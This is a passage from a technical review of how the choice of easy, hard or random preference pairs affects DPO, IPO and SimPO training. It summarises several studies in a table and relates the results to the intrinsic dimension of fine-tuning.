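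The narrow-gap sets are not ideal examples of hard pairs, however, because their responses averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, so the judge was often choosing between two nearly perfect answers. Two mediocre answers with opposite faults would also make a hard pair, and could teach the model much more about which faults matter. In a related test, Melikidze and colleagues used responses from only the 15 largest models and got much worse results. Using responses from five large and five small models worked nearly as well as using all 30.

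They repeated the comparison on collections of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts. The two wide-gap rules still beat the standard alternatives, and under DPO they also beat the original preference datasets on every collection. The collections differ in content as well as size, although the one with 140,000 prompts contains all of the UltraFeedback prompts. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that wide gaps remain useful in larger pools, but they don't show how the advantage changes with size alone.

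Melikidze and colleagues also trained with SimPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains towards a fixed margin instead of widening it without limit. With these two losses, both random pairs and the narrow-gap pairs from DTS did much better than they had under DPO, but only when the datasets were large. Of the results on preference data, this is the closest to the predicted pattern. Even so, the wide-gap rules remained among the best and needed far fewer pairs, so the hard pairs caught up without clearly overtaking them. Random pairs caught up too, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters less with large datasets, rather than that hard pairs work better.

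### Selection during online training

All of these datasets existed before training. In online DPO, the model generates new responses as it learns, a judge labels pairs of them, and training continues on the new labels. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing the pairs carefully helps in this setting. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and collected labels for 10,000 pairs in each run.

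Their selection method, active preference learning, first picks the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, where the model is least certain what to write. From those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins. It therefore chooses pairs that the model already separates widely, although Oh and colleagues call the method uncertainty-based. These pairs are easy by implicit margin if the judge agrees with the model and reversed if it disagrees.

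The method did not consistently beat random selection. In harmlessness tests with three models and four judges, each approach had the higher average win rate in 6 of the 12 combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs had the higher win rate for all three models, by 3 to 19 points. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was slightly higher with the selected pairs. Selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9.

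Selecting pairs did help prevent some training failures. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on random pairs with a weaker judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, with enormous variation between runs. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. A win rate alone can mislead: in one example from the paper, the model was returning only empty responses by step 500, yet the reward model still gave it a win rate above 70%.

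Oh and colleagues did not compare large margins with small ones or vary the number of pairs, so their result is little evidence about when hard pairs might be better. It does suggest that the benefit of selection depends on how much the candidates differ. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, whereas responses from a single model at one point in its training are more alike. If few pairs have large margins, choosing pairs at random is only slightly worse than selecting them by margin.

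### The results by size

The table below covers the main comparisons whose pool size and number of pairs kept are at least roughly known. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the measure in the fourth column.

| Study | Pool | Pairs kept | Measure of difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 61,000 to 93,000 | 2,000 | Explicit margin | Easy beat hard on all three datasets |
| Deng and colleagues | 61,000 to 93,000 | 2,000 | Implicit margin | Easy beat hard on two of three |
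| Deng and colleagues | About 60,000 | 6,000 | Explicit or implicit margin | Easy beat random; no hard set |
| Pattnaik and colleagues | 15,000 | 5,000 | Gap in GPT-4's scores | Hard did worst |
| Pang and colleagues | About 60,000 | 5,000 | Gap in GPT-4's scores | Easy beat medium, and medium beat hard |
| Qi and colleagues | 61,000 to 385,000 | 6,100 to 38,500 | Signed implicit margin | Lowest margins beat random; no easy set |
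| Huang and colleagues | About 60,000 | 24,000 | Explicit margin | Easy beat random; no hard set |
| Huang and colleagues | About 60,000 | 24,000 | Absolute implicit margin | Hard beat random; no easy set |
| Gao and colleagues | 7,000 and 61,000 | 4,200 and 31,000 | Validation loss | Easy beat the whole pool; no hard set |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 49,000 | 31,000 | Implicit margin and a second score | Middle of the ranking beat random |
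| Melikidze and colleagues | 26 million possible pairs | 60,000 | Gap in predicted reward | Easy beat random, and random beat hard, under DPO |
| Oh and colleagues | Generated during training | 10,000 | Prompt entropy, then absolute implicit margin | No consistent difference from random |

Whether easy or hard pairs work better depends more clearly on the kind of margin than on the amount of data. When pairs were ranked by a judge's or reward model's scores, easy pairs beat hard ones in every comparison, from 2,000 pairs to 60,000. Wibisono and colleagues' result with the easiest 20% of pairs supports the same conclusion. Hard pairs did well only when they were chosen by implicit margin and compared with random pairs, and the dataset sizes in those comparisons overlap with those at which easy pairs won.

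Qi and colleagues come closest to varying the size of the pool from which hard pairs are chosen, because they kept a tenth of each of four datasets of different sizes. Their method's lead over random selection did not clearly grow with pool size, and the datasets also differ in who labelled them and what the prompts ask for.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have drawn preference pools of different sizes from one source and compared easy, hard and random pairs at each size. Such a study would also need to account for training length. Pang and colleagues found that the training loss fell more slowly on their hard pairs than on their easy ones, so a model trained on hard pairs may be further from convergence after the same number of passes over the data.

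### How many directions preference training has to learn

The absence of a crossover might only mean that existing datasets are all too small to reach it, or all already past it. To tell which, we would need to know how many examples they have per parameter, the measure the theory uses. With clean labels, the perceptron's crossover from easy to hard comes at about 2 to 2.5 kept examples per parameter. If we count all of a model's parameters, every preference dataset has close to zero examples per parameter. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its abilities, so it may have to learn far fewer parameters than it adjusts.

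Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the intrinsic dimension of ordinary classification tasks. They restricted training to a small, randomly chosen subspace of a model's parameters and looked for the smallest subspace that still worked well. The number of dimensions in that subspace is the task's intrinsic dimension for the model. On a paraphrase recognition task, the model RoBERTa reached 90% of its full performance with just 200 adjustable numbers.

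Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pretraining updates. If this also holds for preference training, a larger model has more pairs per dimension than a smaller one trained on the same dataset. It should then start to benefit from hard pairs with less data, which fits the finding that larger models can use a larger share of the difficult pairs.

More recently, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) instead estimates intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches a target performance with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix. This estimate works for comparing tasks but is too coarse here. Even the thinnest LoRA update to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, so the method could not detect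 a dimension of 200.

A simple picture of DPO suggests a number in between. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO's effect on a model's internal state $\mathbf{h}$ as a shift in one fixed direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\approx\mathbf{h}_0(x)+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}^{\star}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the state before DPO, $\mathbf{d}^{\star}$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. Llama-3-8B's internal states have 4,096 entries, so finding the direction requires learning roughly 4,096 numbers. A reward model that learns only one weight for each entry of a frozen model's final state has the same number of weights. The following table shows the number of kept pairs per dimension under three assumptions, the last of which allows much more complicated changes.

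| Pairs kept | 200 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions | 100,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 60,000 | 300 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 400,000 | 2,000 | 98 | 4 |

With 200 dimensions, hard pairs should work better in every row. With 4,096 dimensions, easy pairs should work better up to about 8,000 to 10,000 kept pairs, and hard pairs after that. With 100,000 dimensions, the switch should come at 200,000 kept pairs or more. So the theory can fit almost any single result unless somebody measures the dimension independently.

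In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, hard pairs still did worse at 60,000 kept pairs. If the clean-label theory applied to their DPO runs, the model would have to be learning more than about 30,000 dimensions, several times the 4,096 in the one-direction picture. Noisy labels, which delay the crossover, could explain part of the discrepancy, and so could stopping training early.

Treating a preference as a single direction is probably too simple. The derivation in *MetaSteer* compares two possible next tokens, and for whole responses it is exact only at the first token where they differ. A fixed shift also can't represent a preference that depends on context, such as brevity for factual questions and detail for advice, and each such dependence adds numbers to learn. However, the entries of a model's internal state are correlated, so the data may vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent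 ways, which would leave fewer numbers to learn.

Another approach is to examine how DPO changes the weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) trained a small Qwen model with DPO and analysed the change in each weight matrix. Each change is a sum of independent directions of different strengths, and a measure of rank estimates how many of them matter. The estimate depended heavily on the measure. Counting the directions needed for 90% of the change's total energy (the sum of its squared entries) gave 54% of the maximum, while the stable rank, which divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction, gave 5%. For a matrix with 1,000 possible directions, these estimates would be about 540 and about 50.

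Both figures were below those for random noise, which scored 72% and 44%, so the DPO update did have structure, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. But Altaf repeated the training with half of the preference labels swapped at random, which leaves nothing to learn about which response is better, and the two measures were almost unchanged, at 54% and 5%. The rank of a weight update therefore reflects how DPO changes a model, whatever the labels, and we can't use it to tell how many directions are needed to learn the preferences.

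Adapting Aghajanyan and colleagues' method would be more informative. A developer could run DPO in random subspaces of increasing size and record the smallest size at which the model reaches, say, 90% of the full improvement on fresh comparisons. Repeating this with swapped labels would show how much of the apparent improvement is unrelated to preferences. The developer could then use the result and the theory to predict a definite crossover before anyone compares easy pairs with hard ones.
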